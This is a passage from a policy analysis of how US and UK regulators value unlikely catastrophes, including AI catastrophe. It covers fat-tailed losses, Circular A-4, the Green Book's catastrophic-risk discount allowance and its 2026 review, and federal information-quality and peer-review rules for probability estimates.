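The usual reply is that a real loss cannot be infinite. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, points out that the theorem needs both a very fat tail and a formula that gives unlimited value to the last bits of consumption. Phillips-Robins caps the loss at human extinction and notes that people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things, so they do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad.

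Limiting how far consumption can fall makes the answer finite but not reliable, because the answer depends on the limit chosen. In the example with γ at 2, removing the risk is worth 2.8 per cent of consumption if consumption cannot fall below a thousandth of its present level, and 5.6 per cent if it cannot fall below a millionth. Nobody has evidence for choosing between these limits. People could not survive at either, so the loss there would consist of deaths rather than lower consumption.

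Valuing the deaths directly avoids this problem as long as the change in probability is small. At $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay $10 to lower her risk of dying by 1 in a million. If a rule lowered the annual probability of extinction by that amount, the 340 million people in the United States would together pay $3.4 billion. The calculation does not require a price for the whole population and cannot produce an infinite value.

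It leaves out future generations, people in other countries and whatever else would be lost with humanity. Estimates of the total loss also differ widely. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, put it at $600 trillion at least, which would make the same rule worth only $600 million. A rule costing $1 billion would therefore pass with the standard value for preventing a death but fail with Posner's figure.

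### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Even if the loss from extinction is finite, a very small probability of it can outweigh everything else in an analysis, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Phillips-Robins compares a programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives with one that has a tiny, poorly known chance of preventing extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the second programme has the higher expected value at almost any probability above zero.

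Posner's example was the particle accelerator, which some scientists had suggested might create a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that would collapse the Earth into an extremely dense sphere. The chance was minute, but by this reasoning regulators should perhaps have banned accelerators, and anyone could stop a project by claiming that it might end the world.

Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off is hard to justify. Most people would prefer a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people. Each exchange looks reasonable, but after enough of them the chance of saving anyone is close to zero. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to explain which exchange was a mistake.

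A more promising answer is to doubt the estimate. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst combines a new estimate with what she already expected and gives less weight to an estimate that is less precise. Suppose rules of a certain kind have net benefits that average zero, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, and that the error in a new estimate is typically as large as the estimate itself. If both follow bell curves, an estimate of X billion dollars should be adjusted to

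X ÷ (1 + X²)

A claimed benefit of $1 billion becomes $500 million, one of $10 billion becomes about $99 million, and one of $100 billion becomes $10 million. Beyond a certain point, a larger claim reduces the adjusted benefit, because it is more likely to reflect an error than a rule with unusually large benefits.

This discount would handle most far-fetched scenarios like strangelets, but it assumes that rules almost never have very large benefits. That is false for pandemics, because a few outbreaks cause most of the deaths, and a rule that prevented one of them would have enormous benefits. If the benefits of AI rules have a similarly fat tail, the analyst should discount a large estimate much less. To set the discount, she would need to decide which past rules resemble an AI rule, and there are few good candidates.

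Opponents of regulation can also appeal to tiny probabilities. AI might find cures for major diseases, so a rule that slows its development has some chance of causing a great many deaths. An agency that counts unlikely dangers in full has to treat unlikely losses from regulation the same way.

### Proposals to name catastrophic risk

Phillips-Robins proposed amending Circular A-4 to instruct agencies to apply benefit-cost analysis to catastrophic risks, which he defines as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. Agencies would have had to consider fat tails and, if the result depended on uncertain estimates of very low probabilities, also give a rigorous qualitative case for the rule. He wrote that no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile general AI.

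He rejected the precautionary principle. A regulator who always avoids the worst possible outcome would have to refuse a heart drug if there were a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials had missed a serious danger, even if the drug would save thousands of lives. The principle is also little help when both choices are dangerous, or when no available policy removes the danger completely.

Phillips-Robins also denies that deep uncertainty is a reason to give up on numbers. He argues, partly following Milton Friedman, that policymakers have to choose, and that their choices imply probabilities whether they state them or not. But a choice may imply only a limit on a probability. If an agency rejects a rule costing $1 billion that is meant to prevent a $10 trillion loss, a risk-neutral reader can infer that the agency thinks the rule lowers the probability of the loss by less than 1 in 10,000,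 but not whether its figure is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20 million, or whether it has a figure at all. The argument therefore supports a break-even analysis better than it supports a full probability distribution.

Phillips-Robins drafted two further proposals that went beyond rulemaking. One was a set of principles under which agencies would not ignore a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. The other was an executive order that would have required relevant agencies to send OIRA a plan for catastrophic risks every year.

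OMB's 2023 draft included a footnote on catastrophes. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the footnote on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, but asked for more. OMB adopted little of what they asked for.

| Request | Final 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Set a minimum time frame for every analysis | No minimum; the analysis should run long enough to include all important effects, where feasible |
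| Make clear that "important" and "likely" effects include very improbable catastrophes | Both words kept without that clarification |
| Give fuller guidance on uncertainty between models | Still mostly in a footnote, which suggests trying several models |
| Use a zero discount rate for irreversible harm | Default rate of 2 per cent |
| Treat any rule that affects catastrophic risk as significant | Refers to the executive order's existing definition |

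In the final footnote, OMB said that for a rule that might prevent a catastrophe, it "may be appropriate" to count long-run effects on future generations as well as the immediate victims. An agency could therefore have counted the benefits of an AI rule to people not yet born, but it did not have to. OMB also told agencies not to shorten an analysis just because later effects were harder to estimate.

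In arguing for a discount rate above zero, OMB reasoned that people's preference for having things sooner may partly reflect the chance that they, or society as a whole, will not be there later. HM Treasury explicitly includes an allowance for catastrophe in the UK discount rate. Neither approach helps an agency show how far its own rule would reduce the risk of extinction or other catastrophe.

The footnote was withdrawn with the rest of the 2023 text. Winter and colleagues had also wanted more guidance on real options where harm is irreversible, and the 2003 text gives less of it than the draft they criticised.

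### The environmental-review rule and Baltimore Gas

US environmental law has had its own test for unlikely catastrophes. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. From 1978, regulations written by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, required a worst-case analysis when important information was missing. In 1986 the council replaced that requirement with one based on evidence.

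Under the 1986 rule, an unlikely catastrophe counted as reasonably foreseeable if it met the test of credible scientific evidence that Legal Planet later borrowed for its proposed wording of Circular A-4. The analysis also had to stay "within the rule of reason", a legal phrase for what is sensible in the circumstances. An agency that lacked essential information and could not reasonably obtain it did not have to calculate a probability, but it had to disclose the gap, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible evidence and evaluate the effects with generally accepted methods.

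The rule no longer applies across the government. The council removed all its regulations under the Act, effective 11 April 2025, after an executive order from President Trump. The Act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable environmental effects, and individual agencies' own procedures may contain language similar to the rule's. But a supporter of an AI rule can now cite the 1986 wording only as a model.

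The rule was never perfectly suited to AI regulation. It applied when an agency's own action, such as licensing a dam, might harm the environment, whereas an AI safety rule is meant to reduce a danger that private companies create, and the main harm would be to people directly. Still, a test that requires credible evidence instead of a numerical probability would suit AI better than Circular A-4 does, because laboratory experiments on AI systems can show that a failure is possible without showing how often it would happen.

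In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court considered the opposite problem, an agency that assumed a risk was zero. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power stations to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment, although it knew this was uncertain. A federal appeals court rejected the assumption, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it.

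The Court noted that the commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, that the assumption had a limited purpose, and that the commission had overestimated other releases, which helped offset any error. It added that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. As Phillips-Robins puts it, the Court has let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances.

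The 1986 rule and the 1983 decision are compatible, because the rule governed what an agency had to discuss and the decision governs how closely a court examines the agency's conclusion. An agency subject to both could describe a possible catastrophe, explain the evidence and then decide that the risk was negligible.

An agency could cite *Baltimore Gas* to defend leaving AI catastrophe out of its analysis, if it had looked at the evidence and explained its reasons. An agency that included a small probability of catastrophe could claim the same deference for its scientific prediction, but it would still have to explain the number. Judicial deference also would not bind OIRA, whose reviewers can ask for an expected value under Circular A-4 even where a court would have accepted zero.

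## The catastrophe allowance in the Green Book's discount rate

Circular A-4 leaves US agencies to supply any probability of catastrophe themselves. UK departments have long used a number that resembles such a probability, the allowance for catastrophic risk in the Green Book's discount rate. Discounting converts future costs and benefits into present values by giving less weight to those that occur later. At 3.5 per cent a year, for example, a benefit of £1,000 in 30 years has a present value of £356.

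### The formula

Until October 2026 the Green Book's rate for the first 30 years of a proposal was 3.5 per cent after inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the supplementary guidance published in February, gives the formula:

r = ρ + μg, where ρ = δ + L

Time preference, ρ, is the sum of pure impatience, δ, and the catastrophic-risk allowance, L. The other term, μg, is the wealth effect. People will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will do them less good. Here g is the expected annual growth of consumption per person, and μ is the elasticity of marginal utility, which the 2023 Circular A-4 took to be 1.4.

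| Part of the formula | Value | Evidence the Treasury cites |
|---|---|---|
| Pure impatience, δ | 0.5% | A 2018 academic review that found 0% to 1% plausible |
| Catastrophic-risk allowance, L | 1.0% | None |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, μ | 1.0 | The 2003 Green Book's 1.0, and later estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 |
| Growth of consumption, g | 2.0% | Past growth of 2.2% (1949 to 2016) and 1.7% (1996 to 2016), among other figures |

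The rate is therefore 0.5 + 1.0 + (1.0 × 2.0) = 3.5 per cent. For effects on life and health, the Treasury left out the wealth effect, because a year of life is worth no less to a richer person. That left a rate of 1.5 per cent, two thirds of which was the catastrophe allowance. At that rate, 1,000 lives saved in 30 years count as 640 saved today. Without the allowance they would count as 861, so the allowance matters a good deal for any rule that mainly prevents deaths in the distant future.

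### What the 1 per cent covers

HM Treasury defines L as "an allowance for unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal" and gives the example of disruption from natural disasters unconnected with the proposal. The allowance also includes a small premium for systemic risk, because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with people's incomes.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that L also combines the risks to humanity's existence, of an individual's death, and of a project becoming obsolete. The guidance does not specify how much of the 1 per cent belongs to each. Most of these events fall far short of extinction. For example, a new type of scanner can make a hospital's equipment obsolete without harming anyone.

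The 1 per cent for L is best understood as a judgement about several risks together, because its origin does little to separate them. The 3.5 per cent rate dates from the 2003 Green Book, which used the same values for μ and g, so time preference must already have accounted for 1.5 per cent. In the 2026 guidance the Treasury "assumes" 1 per cent for L without citing a study or describing a method, although it gives evidence for every other part of the formula. About 1 per cent of the UK population dies each year, so individual mortality could account for the whole allowance, leaving nothing for wars, natural disasters or extinction.

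The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the UK government on the economics of climate change, used a much smaller figure, 0.1 per cent a year, for the narrower risk of extinction. Stern thought it wrong to give future generations less weight merely because they come later, so he discounted their wellbeing only for the chance that they would not exist. His figure was also an assumption, but it was more clearly defined because it covered only extinction.

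### Why the literal reading misleads

If L were a constant 1 per cent annual chance that an event would destroy all of a policy's returns, the chance that the returns lasted 100 years would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of lasting 100 years is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. Taken literally, the two annual rates might suggest that the Treasury thinks catastrophe ten times as likely as Stern did.

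But the two figures measure different things, and an average annual loss of 1 per cent can also come from events that destroy only part of a policy's returns. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an event that permanently cuts the remaining returns by a fifth. The expected loss is again 5% × 20% = 1 per cent a year, and after 100 years the policy will on average produce 37 per cent of its original returns, but there is no chance that they will disappear completely. The discount rate is the same as it would be with a 1 per cent annual chance of total destruction, so we cannot infer the probability of a catastrophe from it.

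Part of L is also a premium rather than a probability, although the Treasury calls the whole 1 per cent "the probability of catastrophic risk". The official schedule does not keep L constant either. The standard rate falls to 3 per cent after year 30 and 2.5 per cent after year 75, because the Treasury is uncertain about the future values of the formula's parts. For proposals lasting more than 50 years, analysts had to test a second, lower set of rates that leaves out pure impatience and falls to 0.86 per cent after 300 years. That rate includes both L and the wealth effect, so L must be below 1 per cent by then unless people are expected to grow poorer.

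A department therefore could not cite the Green Book as official evidence that the annual risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, let alone that AI accounts for any particular share of that risk.

### No credit for reducing the risk

The allowance is also fixed from outside. A department uses the same rate whether its policy has no effect on the chance of catastrophe or halves it. To see what this leaves out, suppose that existing public investments produce benefits of £10 billion a year indefinitely, and that L really is the annual chance of an event that would end them. At a constant discount rate, their present value is

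£10 billion ÷ (2.5% + L)

where 2.5 per cent is the rest of the Green Book rate. A rule that lowered L from 1 to 0.9 per cent would raise the value of these investments by £8.4 billion. Under the Green Book, the department has to use 3.5 per cent both with and without the rule, so the gain does not appear.

| Annual chance of catastrophe | Value before the rule | Value after the rule | True gain | Gain through the fixed rate |
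|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1% to 0.9% | £285.7 billion | £294.1 billion | £8.4 billion | 0 |
| Falls from 2% to 1.9% | £222.2 billion | £227.3 billion | £5.1 billion | 0 |
| Falls from 2% to 1.8% | £222.2 billion | £232.6 billion | £10.3 billion | 0 |

The department could still count the gain separately, as a benefit of the rule, but it would then need the probability of catastrophe both with and without the rule, and L provides neither. If L already includes the danger that the rule removes, the department would also be discounting the rule's benefits as though that danger remained.

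If the Treasury became more worried about AI and raised L, it would put a lower value on the future benefits of making AI safer. Raising L to 2 per cent, for example, would increase the discount rate to 4.5 per cent and cut the present value of a £1 billion benefit in 30 years from £356 million to £267 million. This makes sense for a new bridge, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to use it. It even makes some sense for a safety rule. The table shows that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth less when the remaining risk is higher, since another disaster may destroy the same investments anyway. But a rule that removes a tenth of the total risk is worth more when the total is higher, and raising L does not capture this.

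### A new reason for the same number

The Treasury commissioned an independent review of the discount rate after critics complained that the rate disadvantaged long-term projects. It appointed Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter in December 2025. One of the review's questions was whether L still correctly accounted for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk.

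In their report of 30 June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended keeping L at 1 per cent "with a very different conceptual justification". They treat L purely as a premium for systematic risk, which is the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the wellbeing of society as a whole. For instance, a commuter railway carries more passengers in a boom, so much of its benefit comes when people are better off and need it less.

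This required rejecting the Arrow-Lind theorem, an argument that a government can ignore the risk of individual projects because it spreads that risk so widely. Spreading the risk does not help when many projects do badly in the same recession.

Their evidence supports a range of values around 1 per cent. A model of social welfare that allows for rare disasters supports a premium of about 0.5 per cent. Freeman and Groom derive a figure of 1.9 per cent from financial markets. They start with the extra return that investors require on shares, then reduce it because public projects are less sensitive to the economy and the government can bear risk more cheaply. Survey responses were closer to 1 per cent, and most comparable foreign guidance lies between 0 and 2 per cent. The old figure of 1 per cent therefore remains as a compromise, though readers can now see what it is based on.

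The reviewers also took apart the old mixture. They would leave individual mortality out of the rate and have analysts deal with obsolescence when they estimate a project's benefits. For disasters, they added a new term, R, to the formula for the risk-free rate, which applies to benefits that are certain:

r = δ + μg + R = 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this to 2 per cent after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence. Adding the 1 per cent premium gives a standard rate of 3 per cent.

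The new term has a minus sign, so a possible catastrophe makes the future count for more, because people who might become much poorer have a stronger reason to save. In the old formula, it made the future count for less, because a project's returns might not survive. The new reasoning applies to depressions, wars and most pandemics, but it assumes that there are survivors. An extra pound has no value after extinction, so R is a poor measure of extinction risk, and a department whose rule lowered that risk would still have to count the reduction among the rule's benefits.

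### A lower rate for social insurance

Freeman and Groom made an exception for "social insurance", meaning projects that protect society against severe shocks and pay off most when the economy is in acute decline. For these projects, the premium falls from 1 per cent to −0.5 per cent, and the discount rate for the first 30 years falls to 1.5 per cent.

| Present value of £1 billion | February 2026 rates | Review's standard rates | Review's social-insurance rates |
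|---|---|---|---|
| Received in 10 years | £709 million | £744 million | £862 million |
| Received in 30 years | £356 million | £412 million | £640 million |
| Received in 100 years | £51 million | £78 million | £339 million |

An AI safety rule would have a reasonable claim to the exception. The review applies to regulations as well as spending, and one of its examples is counter-terrorism measures meant to avert the largest attacks. Like an AI rule, those measures work by preventing the disaster. But a department would need the Treasury's explicit consent, which the reviewers wanted given only in exceptional cases. Officials might object that the rule's compliance costs are certain while the shock it guards against has never occurred.

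The lower rate would most increase the present value of benefits in the distant future. If the catastrophe might happen within ten years, moving from 3 to 1.5 per cent raises the present value of preventing it by at most 16 per cent. A tenfold error in the probability would change that value far more. A department that claimed the lower rate should not also give the losses extra weight for risk aversion, because Freeman and Groom treat the two adjustments as alternatives.

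For the largest and most complex projects, and for effects more than 125 years away, the reviewers recommended "explicit welfare analysis" instead of a standard rate. Analysts would model directly how a project would change people's wellbeing. This could suit a rule against extinction better than any adjustment to L. It would also require analysts to state how likely extinction was with and without the rule, which the discount rate had allowed departments to avoid.

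### The actuaries and the Treasury

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the main UK professional body for actuaries, had submitted a paper to the review. In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), published on 3 August, its working group welcomed the greater attention to downside risk and said social insurance fitted closely with how actuaries think about protection. The group did not discuss L. It favoured scenario analysis and stress tests for projects that might transform society, but admitted that practical and consistent methods were still hard to develop.

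The actuaries' examples of social insurance include flood defences, so the category could be broad. A flood in one valley is a disaster for its residents but barely affects national income. Freeman and Groom's argument for a lower rate depends on society as a whole being poorer when the benefits arrive, so it would apply more easily to a flood barrier for London than to one for a village. An AI catastrophe on a national scale would meet this condition.

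The Treasury published its response to the discount rate review on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The UK government updated the Green Book the same day to reflect the discounting changes. The University of York (2026) reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, had confirmed in the Budget that the headline rate would be cut from 3.5 to 3 per cent. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

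The new headline rate equals the reviewers' 2 per cent plus 1 per cent, so the Treasury has probably kept a 1 per cent allowance. The total does not show whether the Treasury now regards that 1 per cent as a premium for systematic risk, or whether it accepted the lower rate for social insurance. Under either interpretation of L, a department proposing an AI rule would need another source for its probability of catastrophe.

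## Quality and peer-review tests for a risk estimate

A US agency that obtains a probability of catastrophe, from experts or any other source, must still show that the figure is good enough to publish. Separate rules govern the quality of the information agencies release, and they are strictest for information that important decisions depend on.

The US information quality guidelines began with the Information Quality Act, a short provision in a spending law that Congress passed in 2000. *Agency Draft Information Quality Guidelines* (Graham, 2002) identifies Representative Jo Ann Emerson as its principal sponsor. She added it at the last moment, and Congress held no hearings or floor debate on it, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Background on Data Quality Guidelines*. The Act required OMB to write guidelines for the whole government. Each agency then had to write its own,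 let affected people seek corrections, and report the complaints it received.

### What the 2002 guidelines cover

OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) divide quality into three parts. Utility is how useful the information is to its intended users. Integrity means that the information is protected from unauthorized changes. Objectivity covers substance, which must be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and presentation, which must also be clear and complete. A table of flood deaths that omits the worst year could fail on presentation even if every figure in it is correct.

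The guidelines do not cover opinions, provided the agency makes clear that it is presenting someone's opinion and not a fact or its own view. An agency could therefore publish a scientist's remark that a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening without that remark having to meet the guidelines. If the agency used that figure to calculate a rule's benefits, however, the guidelines would apply, because they also cover outside information that an agency relies on in making a rule.

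Stricter standards apply to "influential" information, meaning information that an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Many agencies copied this definition without adapting it to their own work, so OMB explained it further in a memorandum, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019). Under the memorandum, information is influential if it is a principal basis for a decision, meaning the agency would find it hard to reach the same decision without it.

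Suppose a rule on electricity grids costs $300 million a year and protects against both ordinary blackouts and a rare solar storm. If preventing the ordinary blackouts is worth $400 million a year, the rule passes without any estimate of the storm's probability, so that estimate is probably not influential. If preventing them is worth only $100 million, the decision depends on the storm, and the estimate has to meet the stricter standards. An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would also have to meet those standards if preventing the catastrophe were a rule's only benefit.

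### What a risk assessment has to report

Congress's 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act set standards for the science behind drinking water rules. OMB told all agencies to "adopt or adapt" these standards when they analyse risks to health, safety or the environment. An agency must use the best available peer-reviewed science, and data collected by accepted methods or, where the decision justifies it, by the best available methods. It must also specify five things, as far as practicable. The figures in the example are made up.

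| What the agency specifies | Example: deaths from blackouts after a solar storm |
|---|---|
| Each population the estimate covers | 20 million people in the region, including 30,000 who use electrical medical equipment at home |
| The expected risk or central estimate for each | 20 deaths a year on average, 12 of them among equipment users |
| Appropriate upper and lower bounds | 2 and 90 deaths a year |
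| Significant uncertainties, and studies that would help resolve them | How many transformers would fail; laboratory tests on older models |
| Peer-reviewed studies for and against the estimate, and how the agency reconciled them | Two studies that disagree on how often such storms occur; the agency gives more weight to the longer record |

A subjective probability can meet this standard, because "best available" is a comparative test and experts' judgement may be the best evidence where nobody has measured a risk. The agency would still have to report the studies that count against its estimate, which is a useful safeguard when the experts on a panel largely agree. The standard also allows either an expected or a central estimate, and the agency should report the expected estimate for a rare disaster.

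Vought added that agencies should describe the probabilities of both optimistic and pessimistic projections, including the best and worst cases. He took this wording from a 2010 memorandum by John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, so administrations of both parties have endorsed it. It makes it harder for an agency to use Circular A-4's permission to present scenarios without probabilities. The agency could argue that a description in words is enough, such as saying that the worst case is possible but much less likely than the others. If it knows too little to say even that, it can only explain why it can't describe the probabilities.

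### Reproducing a subjective probability

Influential information must also be "capable of being substantially reproduced, subject to an acceptable degree of imprecision". The more important the information, the less imprecision OMB accepts. The agency must disclose its data, assumptions and methods in enough detail that a qualified outsider could apply the same methods to the same data and get similar results. It does not have to repeat the analysis itself.

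OMB is more lenient about original data. Agencies can decide, after consulting scientists, which kinds they can reasonably expect others to reproduce. For example, nobody could repeat the radiation exposures from the Chernobyl accident, though researchers can reanalyse the records.

The guidelines do not mention subjective probabilities. The natural way to apply them to expert estimates is to treat the experts' answers as original data and the combined figure as the result of an analysis. Suppose five experts are asked for the annual probability of a serious accident at a new kind of chemical plant, and they answer 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

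| Method of combining the answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 410 |
| Average without the most worried expert | 1 in 1,900 |
| Median | 1 in 1,000 |
| Geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude | 1 in 2,500 |

If the agency publishes the five answers and says that it averaged them, anyone can repeat the calculation. They can also see that one expert accounts for 83 per cent of the average, and that another standard method would have given a figure six times lower. OMB considers transparency useful for finding errors, but thinks its main benefit is that outsiders can judge how far the result depends on the agency's choices.

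An outsider can also repeat the procedure if the agency publishes its questions, its briefing material and how it chose the experts. But a second panel would supply new data, and its answers might differ even if neither team made a mistake. For example, the panels in the EPA's pilot and full studies of fine particles gave quite different answers.

The expert's belief itself cannot be reproduced. If the agency asks the same expert again, she may remember her first answer or have learned something since. Two experts can agree on all the evidence and still give estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A reviewer can use a record of their reasons to check the facts and the logic, but nobody else can retrace the judgement that turns those reasons into a number.

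OMB expects agencies to use expert judgment, and its peer-review rules recognise scientific assessments that apply "best professional judgment to bridge uncertainties". Failing the number because its method exists only in the expert's head would rule out such work. Objectivity is a stronger ground for criticism, because it requires the substance to be accurate and reliable. If the five experts are all badly wrong, an outsider who repeats the calculation will get the same wrong answer.

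Confidentiality need not prevent any of this, because an agency can publish the answers without saying who gave them. If it cannot release its data at all, for example because they contain trade secrets, it must test the robustness of its results especially rigorously and still disclose its sources, methods and assumptions. OMB gives the example of two influential air pollution studies, which the Health Effects Institute arranged to have reanalysed under the original promises of confidentiality. Since 2019, agencies have also been expected to publish any specialised computer code they used, where law and policy allow.

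### Peer review

Under the 2002 guidelines, information that has passed formal, independent, external peer review is generally presumed to be objective. A challenger can rebut the presumption with a persuasive case. OMB did not think journal review was always enough for influential work, and gave the example of a paper in *Science* whose author had falsified the results.

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), which agencies had received in December 2004, made peer review a general requirement for influential scientific information. The bulletin has stricter rules for "highly influential scientific assessments". To fall into this group, a document must evaluate a body of scientific or technical knowledge, and it must meet at least one of two tests:

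- It could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year.
- It is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or has significant interest for several agencies.

Either the agency or the head of OIRA can decide that a document qualifies. A document needs to meet only one test, so an assessment supporting a low-cost rule can still be subject to the stricter review. The first official estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would surely be novel and controversial.

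| Requirement | Influential scientific information | Highly influential scientific assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's own scientists as reviewers | Unusual, but allowed if they did not work on the draft | Barred, with a narrow exception |
| Public comment during the review | Optional | Where feasible and appropriate, with a public meeting |
| Reviewers' names and report | Published | Published, with the reviewers' credentials |
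| Agency's written reply | Optional | Required and published |

The narrow exception is for a leading government scientist who works at another agency in the same department and has essential expertise that is unavailable elsewhere. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must approve the choice in writing.

An agency should choose reviewers first for their expertise, but the group should also represent the range of respected scientific views. The agency must examine reviewers' financial ties to the businesses it regulates, to other interested parties and to the agency itself. Research grants won in open competition are usually acceptable, but consulting contracts may not be. If the agency cannot get the expertise it needs without a conflict of interest, it should consider disclosing the conflict. It would probably have to do so for some reviewers of an estimate of AI catastrophe.

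Reviewers advise on science and leave policy to the agency. They can say that an expert panel's range is too narrow or that the report confuses facts with judgements. They are not supposed to say how much uncertainty is acceptable, so a reviewer who thinks a probability is too uncertain to justify any rule should leave that conclusion out of the review.

The bulletin exempts regulatory impact analyses, because OIRA and other agencies already review them, but it does not exempt the data and models behind them. An agency could publish its analysis of a rule without peer review, but would need peer review for an influential expert elicitation that supplied the probability. In 2019, Vought told agencies to finish peer review of complex models for economically significant rules before sending the draft rule to OIRA. He also told them to ask reviewers how sensitive the conclusions are to the assumptions,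 and to hold a second review if influential information changes significantly after the first. He observed that, fifteen years after the bulletin, only some agencies had robust peer review.

An agency can depart from the ordinary peer-review procedure in several ways. It can rely on the principal findings of a National Academies report, ask the Academies to review its draft, or get OIRA's approval for an alternative. The head of an agency can waive or defer the requirements for a compelling reason. Urgent health and safety information is exempt, and so is some national security information where review would interfere with secrecy or speed. For a probability of catastrophe, a National Academies report would probably be the most persuasive option, because it would be presumed to have had adequate review and would come from outside the agency.

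### Requests for correction and the courts

Anyone affected by information that falls short of the guidelines can send the agency a request for correction. For example, a company covered by the grid rule could argue that the agency had misread a study of solar storms. The agency can reject claims made in bad faith or without justification, and it decides how much correction is appropriate. A requester who disagrees can appeal within the agency.

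Vought found that agencies often took a year or more to give a substantive reply to a request for correction. He set a limit of 120 days, which an agency can exceed only if the requester agrees. The federal standards institute, NIST (2019), was among the agencies that committed to this limit. Agencies must now answer each technical argument and show OMB a draft of the reply. The staff who decide an appeal must not have worked on the first response. A requester can dispute an estimate of 1 in 410, but not whether a risk of that size justifies the rule.

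In Inside Climate News' *How a New White House Memo Could Undermine Science in U.S. Policy*, Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complained that OMB had issued the memorandum without consulting scientists or analysing the costs.

Requesters who lose their appeal have had little success in court. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), trade groups challenged government statements about salt and blood pressure and sought the data behind them. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that they could not sue, because the Act gives outsiders no legal right to information or to its correctness. In *Prime Time International v. Vilsack* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against a cigar company without deciding whether the Act creates such a right, because the guidelines do not cover decisions about particular parties. The same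 court rejected another claim under the Act in *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA* (2015), noting that almost every court to consider the question had found that the Act gives outsiders no rights.

The peer-review bulletin also expressly creates no enforceable right. But opponents can still challenge a final rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, and they can use the records that the quality rules require. OMB requires an agency to discuss the peer review in the preamble to its rule, put the reviewers' report in the official record, and certify there that it followed the bulletin. If the reviewers said that a probability had no adequate basis and the agency used it without adequately answering them, a judge could find the rule arbitrary without ruling on any claim under the Information Quality Act.

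### Executive Order 14303

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (White House, 2025). It requires agencies to use science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent about error and uncertainty, open to falsification and free of conflicts of interest. Its definition of scientific information includes work in probability and statistics and, unlike OMB's definitions, does not exclude opinions, so it would probably cover an elicited probability.

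Employees who use scientific information in decisions must document the uncertainties, including how uncertainty in one part of a model carries through to the rest. A Monte Carlo simulation is one way to trace this. Agencies must also publish influential data and models, including source code, where practicable and lawful. The order does not require agencies to leave out uncertain estimates, so the EPA went beyond it in 2026 when it decided to stop putting money values on health effects.

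The order's wording on unlikely scenarios matters most for catastrophes. Employees must be transparent about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only "where required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". The order does not define these terms. Read literally, the restriction covers only scenarios that are both highly unlikely and overly precautionary, but an official could also read it as covering scenarios that are either. The exception is also broad, because a rare disaster is plainly pertinent to a rule meant to prevent it.

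The order's examples suggest a narrower target, namely officials who treat an improbable case as though they expected it. The White House criticises the National Marine Fisheries Service for basing restrictions on lobster fishing on a worst-case projection for right whales that the agency itself thought very likely wrong, and notes that a federal appeals court overturned the agency's opinion. It also criticises agencies for using a climate scenario that assumes the use of more coal than it may be possible to mine.

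An expected-value estimate weights a disaster's cost by its probability instead of relying on the worst case. If a disaster would cost $500 billion and has an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, the analyst counts $500 million a year, not the full $500 billion, and states the probability openly. An opponent could still argue that 1 in 1,000 is overly precautionary, and the agency would then have to defend the figure.

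The order has two large exceptions. OMB's director can waive any requirement for good cause. For actions that concern foreign or military affairs, national security or homeland security, the head of the agency decides how far the order applies. An AI rule presented as a national security measure might therefore be exempt, though Circular A-4 would still apply to the analysis.

Each agency handles enforcement internally. A senior appointee, usually a political one, oversees the process for judging alleged violations and correcting the science. Apart from what other laws require, this is the only process, and outsiders gain no right to sue. An appointee could call the same scenarios overly precautionary or pertinent, depending on whether they disliked or liked the rule.

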